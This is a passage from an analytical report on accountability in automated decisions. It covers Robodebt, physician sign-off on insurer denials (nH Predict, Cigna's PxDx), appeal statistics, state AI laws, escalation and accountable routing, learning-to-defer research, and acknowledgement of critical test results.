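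The commission was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the cabinet committee that considered the proposal, because colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no new law. It also thought the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability, though it still considered the conduct serious.

Deception also changes who meets the conditions for accountability. An official who believes a false assurance still has the authority to object but doesn't know there is a reason to. A minister who relies on that official's advice can then say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody told him. Because one lie near the start of a pipeline can give everyone after it an excuse, there is good reason to treat misleading a colleague as a serious offence in itself, even when nobody can trace the harm that followed.

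Misleading the Ombudsman did a different kind of damage, because it weakened a forum in Bovens's sense, a body that could demand an explanation. The Ombudsman could not properly question the scheme's legality without the advice that raised the problem. The government kept averaging people's income for more than two and a half years after Wilson's replies. An honest reply would have given the Ombudsman a much better chance of stopping this, though it might not have been enough.

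Even these findings did not lead to a prosecution. The commission can compel people to answer questions, but a criminal court cannot use those answers against them. Withnell admitted to the commission he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and Wilson conceded she had probably left out the legal advice. These admissions helped establish the truth, but the commission thought that without them a jury could reasonably doubt what each of them had known or done.

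The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that both officials had already retired from the public service. They were not a moral crumple zone, since they were senior and the commission blamed them only for statements they controlled. But the findings against them do not cover the scheme itself. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 waited ten years for an official finding of corruption, and it concerned what officials had told one another, not the debt.

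## Physician sign-off on insurance denials

Robodebt raised many debts that no official had checked. A natural remedy is to let only qualified people make harmful decisions, and American health insurers already do this for many refusals. They require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. If an insurer wants to refuse on medical grounds, a doctor or another clinician usually has to sign off on the refusal.

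A physician's signature on a denial should mean that a clinician has judged whether the patient needs the treatment. It should also give the patient a named person to question and put that person's professional standing at some risk. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had jurisdiction over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation. Not every state's board claims this power, and patients who never learn the doctor's name can't file a complaint against them.

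### From request to refusal

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has broken her hip, and her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and therapy. She gets Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The plan must cover the stay if, among other things, she needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient.

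The insurer's software may approve the request at once. Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy organisation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes human review at naviHealth, a subsidiary that handles requests for UnitedHealth and other insurers. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, can approve a request but cannot refuse it. If the coordinator can't tell whether the patient qualifies, a licensed physician called a medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

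| Stage | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The insurer's software | Approve, or pass the request to a person |
| First review | A care coordinator | Approve, or refer to a doctor |
| Medical review | A medical director | Approve or refuse |
| Appeal to the insurer | A doctor who did not make the first decision | Reverse or uphold the refusal |
| Outside review | An independent body that works for Medicare | Reverse or uphold the refusal |

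naviHealth has about 460 coordinators for new requests, another 1,500 for patients already in a facility, and 122 medical directors. Since only the medical directors can refuse, a patient's protection depends on what they do before they sign.

### Does the software deny care?

When criticized, insurers commonly reply that AI does not deny care. UnitedHealth makes this argument about nH Predict, a naviHealth tool that compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long she will stay in a facility and what help she will need afterwards. UnitedHealth says that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

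Critics answer that software can still select which patients a doctor may refuse, because requests it approves never reach a doctor. If the insurer tightens its rules for automatic approval, doctors will review more requests and wrongly refuse some of the additional ones, even if they are no more careless than before.

The timing of reviews has a similar effect. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule checks on whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator has the final say. Suppose the woman needs 30 days in the facility, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. If the only review is on day 28, her risk is 5%. If nH Predict forecasts a short stay and the coordinator reviews her on days 14, 21 and 28, her risk is about 14%, even though equally good doctors sign any refusals in both cases.

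UnitedHealth points out that Medicare's own rules call for periodic assessments, and that an expected discharge date gives a coordinator time to arrange help at home. Both points are fair, since somebody has to decide when to review a patient, and a forecast may be better than a fixed timetable. But this means the signing doctor can answer only for the refusal, and the system owner has to answer for the approval rules and the review dates, because they determine which cases reach the doctor.

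If medical directors deny nearly every case that coordinators refer to them, the coordinators may in effect be making the decisions. As with override rates, though, the denial rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because the coordinators might be referring only cases that clearly warrant denial.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known accusation about physician sign-off involves Cigna, another large insurer, and bills for treatment that patients had already received. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks each billed treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. ProPublica reported, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper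 claim denial lawsuit*.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, the equivalent of about 29 doctors working full-time for the two months. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, reports that the complaint against Cigna accuses its doctors of denying claims in batches. That would explain the average, since a doctor who takes a minute to approve 50 denials at once spends 1.2 seconds on each.

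Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx would seem to fit one definition that KFF quotes, a procedure or set of rules applied to a dataset for a purpose, but the label does not change a patient's objection to an unpaid bill.

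A stronger defence would be that doctors had already exercised their judgement when they wrote the list. If they had good evidence that a blood test is useless for a certain diagnosis, nobody needs to reconsider the question for each of 5,000 bills. But then the doctors who wrote the rule should be accountable for it. A second doctor's signature on each bill only makes it look individually reviewed, and it won't catch a wrong diagnosis code typed by a patient's clinic.

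This defence would also be hard to reconcile with Cigna's policies, which the plaintiffs say promised customers that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court has dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits and the remaining claims that Cigna's answer lists for three of the named plaintiffs. Two others are still suing. Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides agreed that Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027, subject to the judge's approval. The court has not yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

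Insurers can deny claims in bulk without any AI. According to KFF, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims without judging whether each patient had needed the care. The administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate people whose claims it had improperly denied.

### The case against nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for almost a year, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

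According to internal documents reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target makes more sense as an average over many patients, but a coordinator who had let one patient stay an extra week would then have had a reason to end other stays early.

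The alleged target is compatible with UnitedHealth's statement that only doctors refuse care. Coordinators could not deny care, but they could refer a patient to a doctor sooner, and the doctor might never hear about the target. A sign-off rule that regulates only the doctor's decision would not address this pressure on coordinators.

The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs go ahead with their claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

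In March 2026 a magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, decided which evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers, among other things:

- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care
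- records of the company's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of its members
- any savings that UnitedHealth projected for this type of care when it bought naviHealth
- contact details for the staff who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class

The pay and performance records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. Elkins did not make UnitedHealth produce nH Predict's source code, data or rules. That probably hurts the plaintiffs less than it might seem, because the code could show how nH Predict calculated 19 days but not whether a doctor felt free to ignore the number.

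Elkins limited the request to 300 patients because UnitedHealth had objected that thousands of current and former employees took part in these decisions. More than two years into the lawsuit, the plaintiffs were still trying to find out who made the decisions for most of the people they hope to represent, although sign-off is supposed to make that easy.

None of this is a finding against UnitedHealth, and the order leaves open whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The order cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the tool at the same time, so either could have caused the increase, as could a stricter policy unrelated to the software.

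UnitedHealth got an extra month to produce the documents (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action. Elkins (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026) expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's insurer stopped paying.

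### The refusals nobody appeals

The best figures on how often doctors' refusals are overturned on appeal come from the Inspector General of the US health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

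Of every 100 refusals, patients appealed 18 and insurers reversed about 17. Those reversals are worrying by themselves, but the full extent of the problem depends on how many of the 82 unappealed refusals would also have been reversed on appeal.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in every 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 95%, the same as on appeal | 95 |

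This table counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, but some may not be. A hospital often sends more evidence with an appeal, so the first doctor may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available. An insurer may also reverse a refusal it still thinks was right, because upholding it would require sending the case to an outside reviewer.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the 82 resemble the 18. Hospitals are more likely to appeal when they think they will win, which would make the unappealed refusals sounder on average. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have a strong case and no one to help them appeal. Others can't wait for an answer, so they go home or pay for the care themselves.

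Checking a random sample of refusals avoids this problem. In 2022 the Inspector General checked such a sample for prior authorisation of all kinds of care and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The study covered more services and an earlier year, so its figure cannot be used in the table for skilled nursing. But it suggests that the success rate on appeal can be many times higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong.

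The same caution applies to the widespread online claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that is right, 100,000 patients who lost coverage would have brought 200 appeals and won 180 of them. Nobody can calculate from those numbers how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

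naviHealth did worse than the average in the Inspector General's figures. It handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did their own reviews and 9% at other contractors. It therefore issued nearly three in five of all the refusals. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal.

These figures may not reflect the effect of nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the requests that HHS OIG examined. The figures also concern admission to a facility, while Lokken's case is about the end of a stay. And HHS OIG compared companies, not decisions with and without an algorithm, so differences in patients, staff training or instructions could explain the gap.

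If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the figures look worse for physician sign-off. Physicians would have made every one of those denials without help from nH Predict, and the insurers still reversed almost all of those that patients appealed.

The Inspector General asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to address whatever is going wrong in the first reviews and to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. With this data, CMS could notice a contractor that loses 97% of its appeals without waiting for a special investigation. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations about first reviews.

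### Rules in California, Arizona and the WISeR pilot

Congress has passed no significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so the states have written most of the new rules. Digital Health Insights counts nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's HB 2175 in July 2026.

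The federal government is extending prior authorisation to some treatments in traditional Medicare, which has required it for only a limited set of services. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began in January 2026, and AI companies run its reviews in six states.

| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make a medical refusal | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director | A licensed clinician at the company running the review |
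| What the reviewer must consider | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | The individual case, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation | Whether the request meets Medicare's coverage rules |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Reviewers' or companies' pay | Not covered | Not covered | The company earns a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for quality |
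| Independence | Software may not replace a clinician's decision | The director must use independent medical judgement | The clinician works for a company that gains from refusals |

California has the most useful rule on what a reviewer must read. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer that denied claims on medical grounds at that speed would struggle to defend itself. Arizona's requirement to review each case individually seems to rule out approving denials in batches. Arizona's ban on relying solely on a recommendation is weaker, because a doctor who glances at the file has arguably relied on something else too.

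These laws have limited reach. KFF notes that most of them concern medical necessity and may not cover administrative denials, so an insurer could argue that a mismatch between a diagnosis and a procedure code is only a billing matter. Federal law generally exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most workers with employer insurance. Neither state law would help the woman with the broken hip much, because Medicare Advantage plans are governed mainly by federal rules. Those rules require a health professional to review medical denials and forbid decisions by software that doesn't account for a patient's circumstances.

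State protections may also shrink. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, while leaving states some power to protect consumers. It isn't clear whether the override would cover laws that require physicians to sign off on insurance denials.

Some states regulate the software as well as the final decision. California requires insurers to periodically review and revise their tools for accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. Inspectors could examine how the software selects cases for review, which a physician's signature on a denial does not reveal.

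WISeR's defenders can point to a steep rise in Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a type of wound covering that the pilot reviews. By CMS's account, annual spending on them grew from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Traditional Medicare usually pays claims before reviewing them, if it reviews them at all. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients, so a refusal sometimes protects them as well as taxpayers. CMS says clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request, and providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

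The objection is that the companies earn money from refusals. Suppose a company's share is 10% and a nerve-stimulator implant costs $30,000. The company earns $3,000 if its clinician's refusal prevents the operation, and nothing if the clinician approves it. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, which should help if the quality measures detect wrongful refusals. But if patients in the pilot challenge refusals as rarely as people seeking skilled nursing do, most wrongful refusals will go undetected and the company will still be paid for them.

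Lower spending would not be enough to show that the pilot succeeded, because wrongly refusing an implant saves Medicare as much as correctly refusing one. CMS would also need an independent reviewer to check a sample of the refusals.

### What a signature should record

If an insurer's medical director refuses to cover a patient's stay in a nursing facility and signs a form with the words "not medically necessary", the form shows who signed it but not whether the doctor read the patient's file. The hospital also can't tell from the form what to dispute.

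A more useful record might read: "Walks 40 metres with a frame. Therapist's note of 3 June recommends three sessions a week, and her daughter can stay with her. Does not need skilled care daily. Would approve if the wound needs daily nursing." This decision may still be wrong, for example if the daughter has gone back to work. But the hospital can correct the mistake in one phone call, and a medical board or a court could judge whether the doctor reasoned carefully.

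The insurer's system can also automatically record which documents the doctor opened and for how long, what the software or the coordinator had recommended, and whether the doctor saw that recommendation before deciding. The order matters because a doctor who sees the recommendation first may defer to it, a tendency known as automation bias. Review times can mislead, since a simple refusal can be quick and a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. A few short reviews prove little, but thousands of refusals at about a second each would be hard to explain.

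Software can now write a convincing explanation, so a detailed note does not prove that the doctor did the reasoning in it. One check is to let the treating doctor phone the doctor who signed the denial and ask about the case. Another is to have a second doctor review a sample of denied claims without being told the original decision. If the second doctor would have approved a third of them, the sign-off is not a reliable safeguard, however good the notes are.

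An insurer should also record the targets and pay rules that applied to the doctor and the coordinator, and each doctor's caseload, because individual files can't provide this evidence. With 122 medical directors working seven hours a day, naviHealth could spend 20 minutes on each of about 2,560 cases a day. If its doctors were deciding 10,000 cases a day, they would have about five minutes for each, and changing the wording on the form could not make up for the lack of time.

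## Escalation paths and routing to an accountable person

An escalation path is a set route for passing a case to someone who can decide it when the reviewer lacks the time, expertise or authority. A medical director with five minutes to review a refusal, or a fraud analyst with 79 seconds to review a payment, will sometimes get such a case. Without an escalation path, the people affected by a decision have to reach someone more senior on their own, and those with help from a lawyer or politician do best, as at Bank of America and TennCare.

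### Escalating a held payment

In the earlier example of the tenant's £900 rent payment, the filter has flagged the payment and the analyst has read the tenant's message about moving. The message contradicts the flag but doesn't prove that the landlord is genuine. The times and limits in this example are invented.

| Step | When the path works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The file contradicts the flag, so the analyst escalates the payment at 10:10 | The analyst must justify escalating but not holding, and so holds |
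| Recipient | The fraud specialist on duty, by name | A shared inbox that eight people can read |
| Information sent | The payment, the reason for the flag, the tenant's message and a question: is the landlord genuine? | Only the score, so the specialist starts from nothing |
| Acceptance | The specialist accepts the case at 10:20 | The software counts delivery as acceptance |
| Deadline | A decision by noon | The clock starts only when someone opens the case |
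| Next recipient | The duty manager, if noon passes | A deputy who is away on the same training day |
| Default action | The bank releases the payment at 17:00 unless someone has recorded grounds to hold it | A timer closes the case and the payment stays on hold |
| Record | Who decided, when, and on what evidence | The word "resolved" |
| Feedback | The system owner sees how many flags on new tenants were wrong | Specialists correct the same mistake 200 times and nobody changes the filter |

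The bank's shared inbox fails even if all eight people who read it are conscientious, because each can reasonably expect a colleague to reply. The bank can keep the inbox if one person on each shift is responsible for assigning incoming messages.

Automatically closing inactive cases makes sense for questions about forgotten passwords, but not for held payments. Closing the case removes the payment from every work list and reduces the number of open cases in the manager's report, while the tenant's money is still held. When the deadline passes, the software has to change what happens to the payment, not just close the case.

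Escalation also achieves little if the specialist can't reverse the action. If the specialist can only recommend a release and a supervisor has to approve it, the bank has added a step but no authority. The problem was worse at Bank of America, where phone agents generally could not unfreeze an account. A bank can check its own escalation path by asking what each recipient can reverse alone and how quickly.

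### When escalation is worth the cost

Escalation pays when the expected saving from correcting mistakes is greater than the cost of the review:

*chance of error* × *chance that review corrects it* × *loss from the error* > *cost of review*.

If the first decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, the specialist corrects half of those mistakes, and a mistake costs £400, the expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 0.5 × £400 = £10, so a review that costs £6 is worth having.

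Suppose the specialist's caseload doubles, so they skim the files and correct only 20% of the mistakes. The benefit falls to £4, and each £6 review loses £2 on average. With these figures, review costs more than it saves once the specialist corrects fewer than 30% of mistakes. The record may not show the loss, because the specialist still signs every decision.

The bank could respond by escalating fewer cases. At a 20% correction rate, review is worthwhile only for cases with more than a 7.5% chance of error. Escalating only those would also shorten the specialist's queue, which might bring the correction rate back up.

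The formula leaves out mistakes that the specialist introduces. If the specialist wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions, and each mistake also costs £400, the loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × £400 = £7.60 per case. That leaves £2.40 of the original £10 benefit, so the review now costs more than it saves, even if the specialist catches half the errors.

Someone also has to decide whose losses count. If £300 of the £400 loss falls on the customer and the bank counts only its own £100, the benefit of escalating appears to be £2.50 and the bank will not escalate. The customer's losses can include losing a flat because a payment was late.

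### Why queues grow before staff reach capacity

A specialist who averages ten minutes per case can decide six cases an hour, but can still fall behind when 5.7 arrive per hour. Cases arrive in bursts, some take much longer than ten minutes, and idle time in a quiet period can't be used for cases that arrive later.

The standard formula for a simple queue gives the average wait as the review time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely.

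| Cases arriving per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Raising the load from 90% to 95% of capacity adds about two cases to a seven-hour day and more than doubles the long-run average wait. A specialist who starts each morning with an empty queue would not reach the longest waits by the afternoon, but one who starts with yesterday's backlog might. If cases arrive faster than six an hour, the queue keeps growing until someone adds staff or sends fewer cases.

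If two specialists working at 90% of capacity share one queue, the average wait falls from 90 minutes to about 43, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But cases in a shared queue can easily end up with nobody taking responsibility for them. The bank can get most of the benefit of both arrangements by keeping cases in a common queue under one duty lead, who is accountable for each case until a specialist accepts it.

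### Letting a model choose the reviewer

In learning to defer, a model estimates who is most likely to decide a case correctly, then either decides it or passes it to that person. An older method, dating from 1970, passes on the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. David Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how well the person would do. A model should keep a difficult case if the available reviewer would be even more likely to get it wrong.

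With several reviewers, the best assignment depends on the differences between them. For example, a senior analyst might get 95% of routine alerts and 80% of hard ones right, while a junior analyst gets 90% and 60%. Suppose there are 100 alerts of each kind and each analyst has time for 100. If the senior takes the hard alerts and the junior takes the routine ones, they get 170 right. The reverse gives 155, and random assignment gives about 163.

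*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to fraud alerts. Many of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Their system has three parts: a model that predicts fraud, a model that predicts whether each analyst will judge a given alert correctly, and a program that assigns a batch of alerts without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The system needs only one analyst's decision per training case, which is closer to the records a bank would have, whereas earlier methods generally required every analyst's decision on every case.

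The test used a public dataset of a million artificial applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and the fraud model each took roughly a tenth of the alerts. The six scenarios differed in the number of alerts and the cost of rejecting an honest applicant, and each had 25 variations.

Alves and colleagues report that their system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost as much as about 18 wrongly rejected applications. The cost per 100 alerts there was equal to 4.6 missed frauds when the fraud model decided alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with an earlier method and 3.4 with the new one.

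In another scenario, where false alarms carried a very small penalty, the system did no better than random assignment. Its model of the analysts' abilities could not reliably predict when they would be right. The analysts were simulated, and their mistakes followed a formula. Real analysts get tired, learn from one another and may change their behaviour when they realise how a system is assigning their work. The experiment shows that the method can find a pattern in people's mistakes if there is one, but not how strong that pattern would be in a real fraud team.

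In more recent work, *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) study a system that learns what each reviewer is good at while assigning work within capacity limits. They prove that the best rule takes each reviewer's expected accuracy and subtracts a "shadow price" that reflects how scarce that reviewer's time is. In the example above, a price of 10 points on the senior's time lowers their score to 85 on routine alerts, below the junior's 90, and to 70 on hard ones, still above the junior's 60. The senior therefore gets only the hard alerts. The system raises a reviewer's price after giving them more than their share of work, then lets it fall again.

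In tests with human judgements, conventional classifiers and language models, this method outperformed assignment that ignored the content of the task. But Wu and colleagues limit each reviewer's share of the work only over the long run, so a reviewer could receive the right number of cases over a month and still get too many in one morning.

Other researchers model the review queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Lykouris and Weng in which a classifier learns from human reviews while also controlling which cases enter the queue and in what order. Saketos and colleagues study a language model that can either answer a question or defer it to a queue of experts. The best policy defers a question only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the combined cost of the review and the congestion it adds. As the queue grows,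 the system defers a question only if its own answer would be even less reliable.

We can add their approach to the £10 example. After the £6 cost of review, £4 remains to cover delay. If the specialist decides one case every ten minutes and each ten minutes of waiting costs the customer 50p, a payment with seven others ahead of it takes 80 minutes and uses up the £4. If the queue is longer, the first analyst should decide. The true limit on queue length is lower, because the payment also delays any cases that arrive after it.

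The system gets feedback on the language model's answer only when an expert reviews it. Fraud filters have the same selective-labels problem. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system use pessimistic estimates of accuracy for kinds of answers that experts have rarely checked, so that it sends more of them for review. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when a backlog formed, but none when experts cleared each question before the next arrived.

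In the model, specialists are always right, however long their queue. If overload cuts their correction rate from 50% to 20%, a long queue is a stronger reason not to escalate than it is in the model. Two tenants with identical payments could also be treated differently because one paid at a busy hour, which is unfair.

### When the best reviewer can't act

A system that assigns cases purely by accuracy may send a £900 rent payment to a junior analyst who used to work for a letting agent, because she is the reviewer most likely to be right about it. She can recognise the landlord as genuine, but if her limit for releasing payments is £500, she can't release the money.

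A similar problem arises if she works for a contractor that can't speak to customers, or if her shift ends before the tenant calls. Accuracy measures only whether someone would give the right answer, not whether they have the authority to act on it, know that the case is theirs, or will be available to explain it. In the models of Alves, Wu, Saketos and their colleagues, a case that reaches a reviewer eventually gets a decision, and that decision takes effect. In a bank, the case may never get a decision, or the decision may have no effect.

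The simplest solution is to have the system exclude anyone who lacks the necessary authority or isn't on duty, then choose the most accurate of the people who remain. This may reduce accuracy, for example by four percentage points if the junior would be right 92% of the time and the best authorised specialist 88%. The bank could instead raise the junior's limit, which may be better if she is regularly right about payments she can't release.

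### How accountable routing works

Accountable routing sends each case to a named role that has the information, time and authority to decide it, and records that someone in that role accepted the case. It applies from the first assignment, while an escalation path handles exceptions.

*Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure* draws on interviews with 46 people at two hospitals to propose a similar handoff for urgent test results. Laboratory staff identify the problem and an authorised receiver, who confirms the message. Someone then reaches the clinician responsible for the decision, documents what that clinician did or why they did nothing, and escalates if the case stalls. The handoff is meant to prevent what the researchers call "unowned notification", in which the information arrives but nobody takes responsibility for the next step. They did not measure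 whether patients did better.

For a bank or benefits agency, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before any cases arrive, the deployer lists which roles may decide each kind of case, what each can reverse, and who fills the role on every shift.
2. The software chooses an eligible person who is on duty and has room for another case. It sends them the evidence, the recommendation, the question to answer, the deadline and the default action.
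3. The recipient accepts the case, or declines it because they lack authority, information or time, or have a conflict of interest. The sender or duty lead remains the case owner until someone accepts.
4. If the recipient declines or doesn't respond in time, the case goes to the next role. The last person on the list can't decline and must either decide the case or find someone who will.
5. The case owner decides, checks that the decision has taken effect, and tells the affected person whom to contact about it.
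6. The system owner receives the outcome, along with any refusals and missed deadlines.

Without the third step, the analyst's responsibility would end when they pressed "send", and no one would be responsible for the payment until the specialist noticed it. The fifth step is easy to overlook because people tend to think a case is finished once they have made a decision. A specialist may click "release" and never learn that another control has kept the payment on hold.

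A decision record should contain the reasons and evidence that a physician's sign-off needs, and also show how the case reached its owner. For the rent payment, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Hold: new payee, unusually large payment |
| Question | Is the payee a genuine landlord? |
| Route | Analyst to fraud specialist at 10:10, accepted at 10:20 |
| Conditions | Six cases waiting, decision due by noon |
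| Authority | Specialist can release payments up to £5,000 |
| Evidence read | Tenant's message, tenancy agreement, name on the payee's account |
| Decision | Release: the landlord in the agreement owns the account, and the tenant confirmed the address by phone |
| Effect | Payment left the bank at 11:42 |
| Contact | Payments review desk, with a case number |

The software can fill in most of this, so the specialist needs to write only a one-sentence decision. To protect staff from harassment, the record gives the tenant a desk to call instead of the specialist's name, but the bank can still identify who made the decision.

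### Do acknowledgements improve follow-up of test results?

Hospitals have a similar system for critical test results, which are so abnormal that a patient may be in immediate danger. Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have required the American hospitals it accredits to have written procedures for who reports these results, to whom, and how quickly. In an earlier version of the goal, the aim was to inform "the responsible licensed caregiver" in time for prompt treatment (Joint Commission, 2024). Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* give laboratories 30 minutes to report a result, preferably by speaking to a physician.

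These rules cover delivery of the result. Some hospitals also require a clinician to acknowledge it, usually by clicking a button, and this does increase acknowledgement. Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020), in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, studied an Australian emergency department where clinicians had acknowledged 70.6% of 1,654 radiology reports in one month. After the department made electronic acknowledgement compulsory, clinicians acknowledged all 1,423 reports in the month studied.

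Two outside physicians reviewed the 157 abnormal reports that went unacknowledged before the change and judged 54 of them clinically significant. Half of those carried a moderate likelihood of harm if nobody followed them up. But Li and colleagues note that they can't tell whether patients received better care after the change. The department also gave senior physicians daily sessions for reviewing results, so the button was not the only difference.

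Some evidence suggests that acknowledging an alert does little by itself. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked about 1,200 alerts for critical scans in the US veterans' health system. Four weeks later, patients still lacked timely follow-up for 7.3% of the alerts that clinicians had acknowledged and 9.7% of those they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

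When an alert went to two clinicians, the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high as when it went to one. Each clinician may have left the matter to the other, though patients with two clinicians may also have had more complicated care. When the radiologist also spoke to someone, the odds were 88% lower. Radiologists probably phoned about the most alarming scans, so the call itself may explain only part of the difference.

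AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored study shows* reports that after the researchers phoned clinicians about the 92 missed cases, half of the patients received follow-up within a week. Eleven of the 92 alerts concerned new cancer diagnoses.

Finding the right clinician can be the hardest part of escalating a critical result. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* reports that clinicians at a South African hospital acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within 24 hours, and that automatic text messages were no faster than phone calls. It notes that the clinician who requested the test may be off duty when the result arrives. Faster messages can't solve this problem, but sending results to a role that someone fills on every shift would.

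Randomised trials of broader programmes have been disappointing. Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, coached teams at 11 veterans' medical centres to reduce missed results that might indicate lung or bowel cancer. The follow-up rate rose by 0.4 percentage points for lung cancer and fell by 0.8 for bowel cancer, and neither change was statistically significant. Each team chose measures from a list. Ten of the 11 gave patients better access to their results, but none gave clinicians more time to review and act on them.

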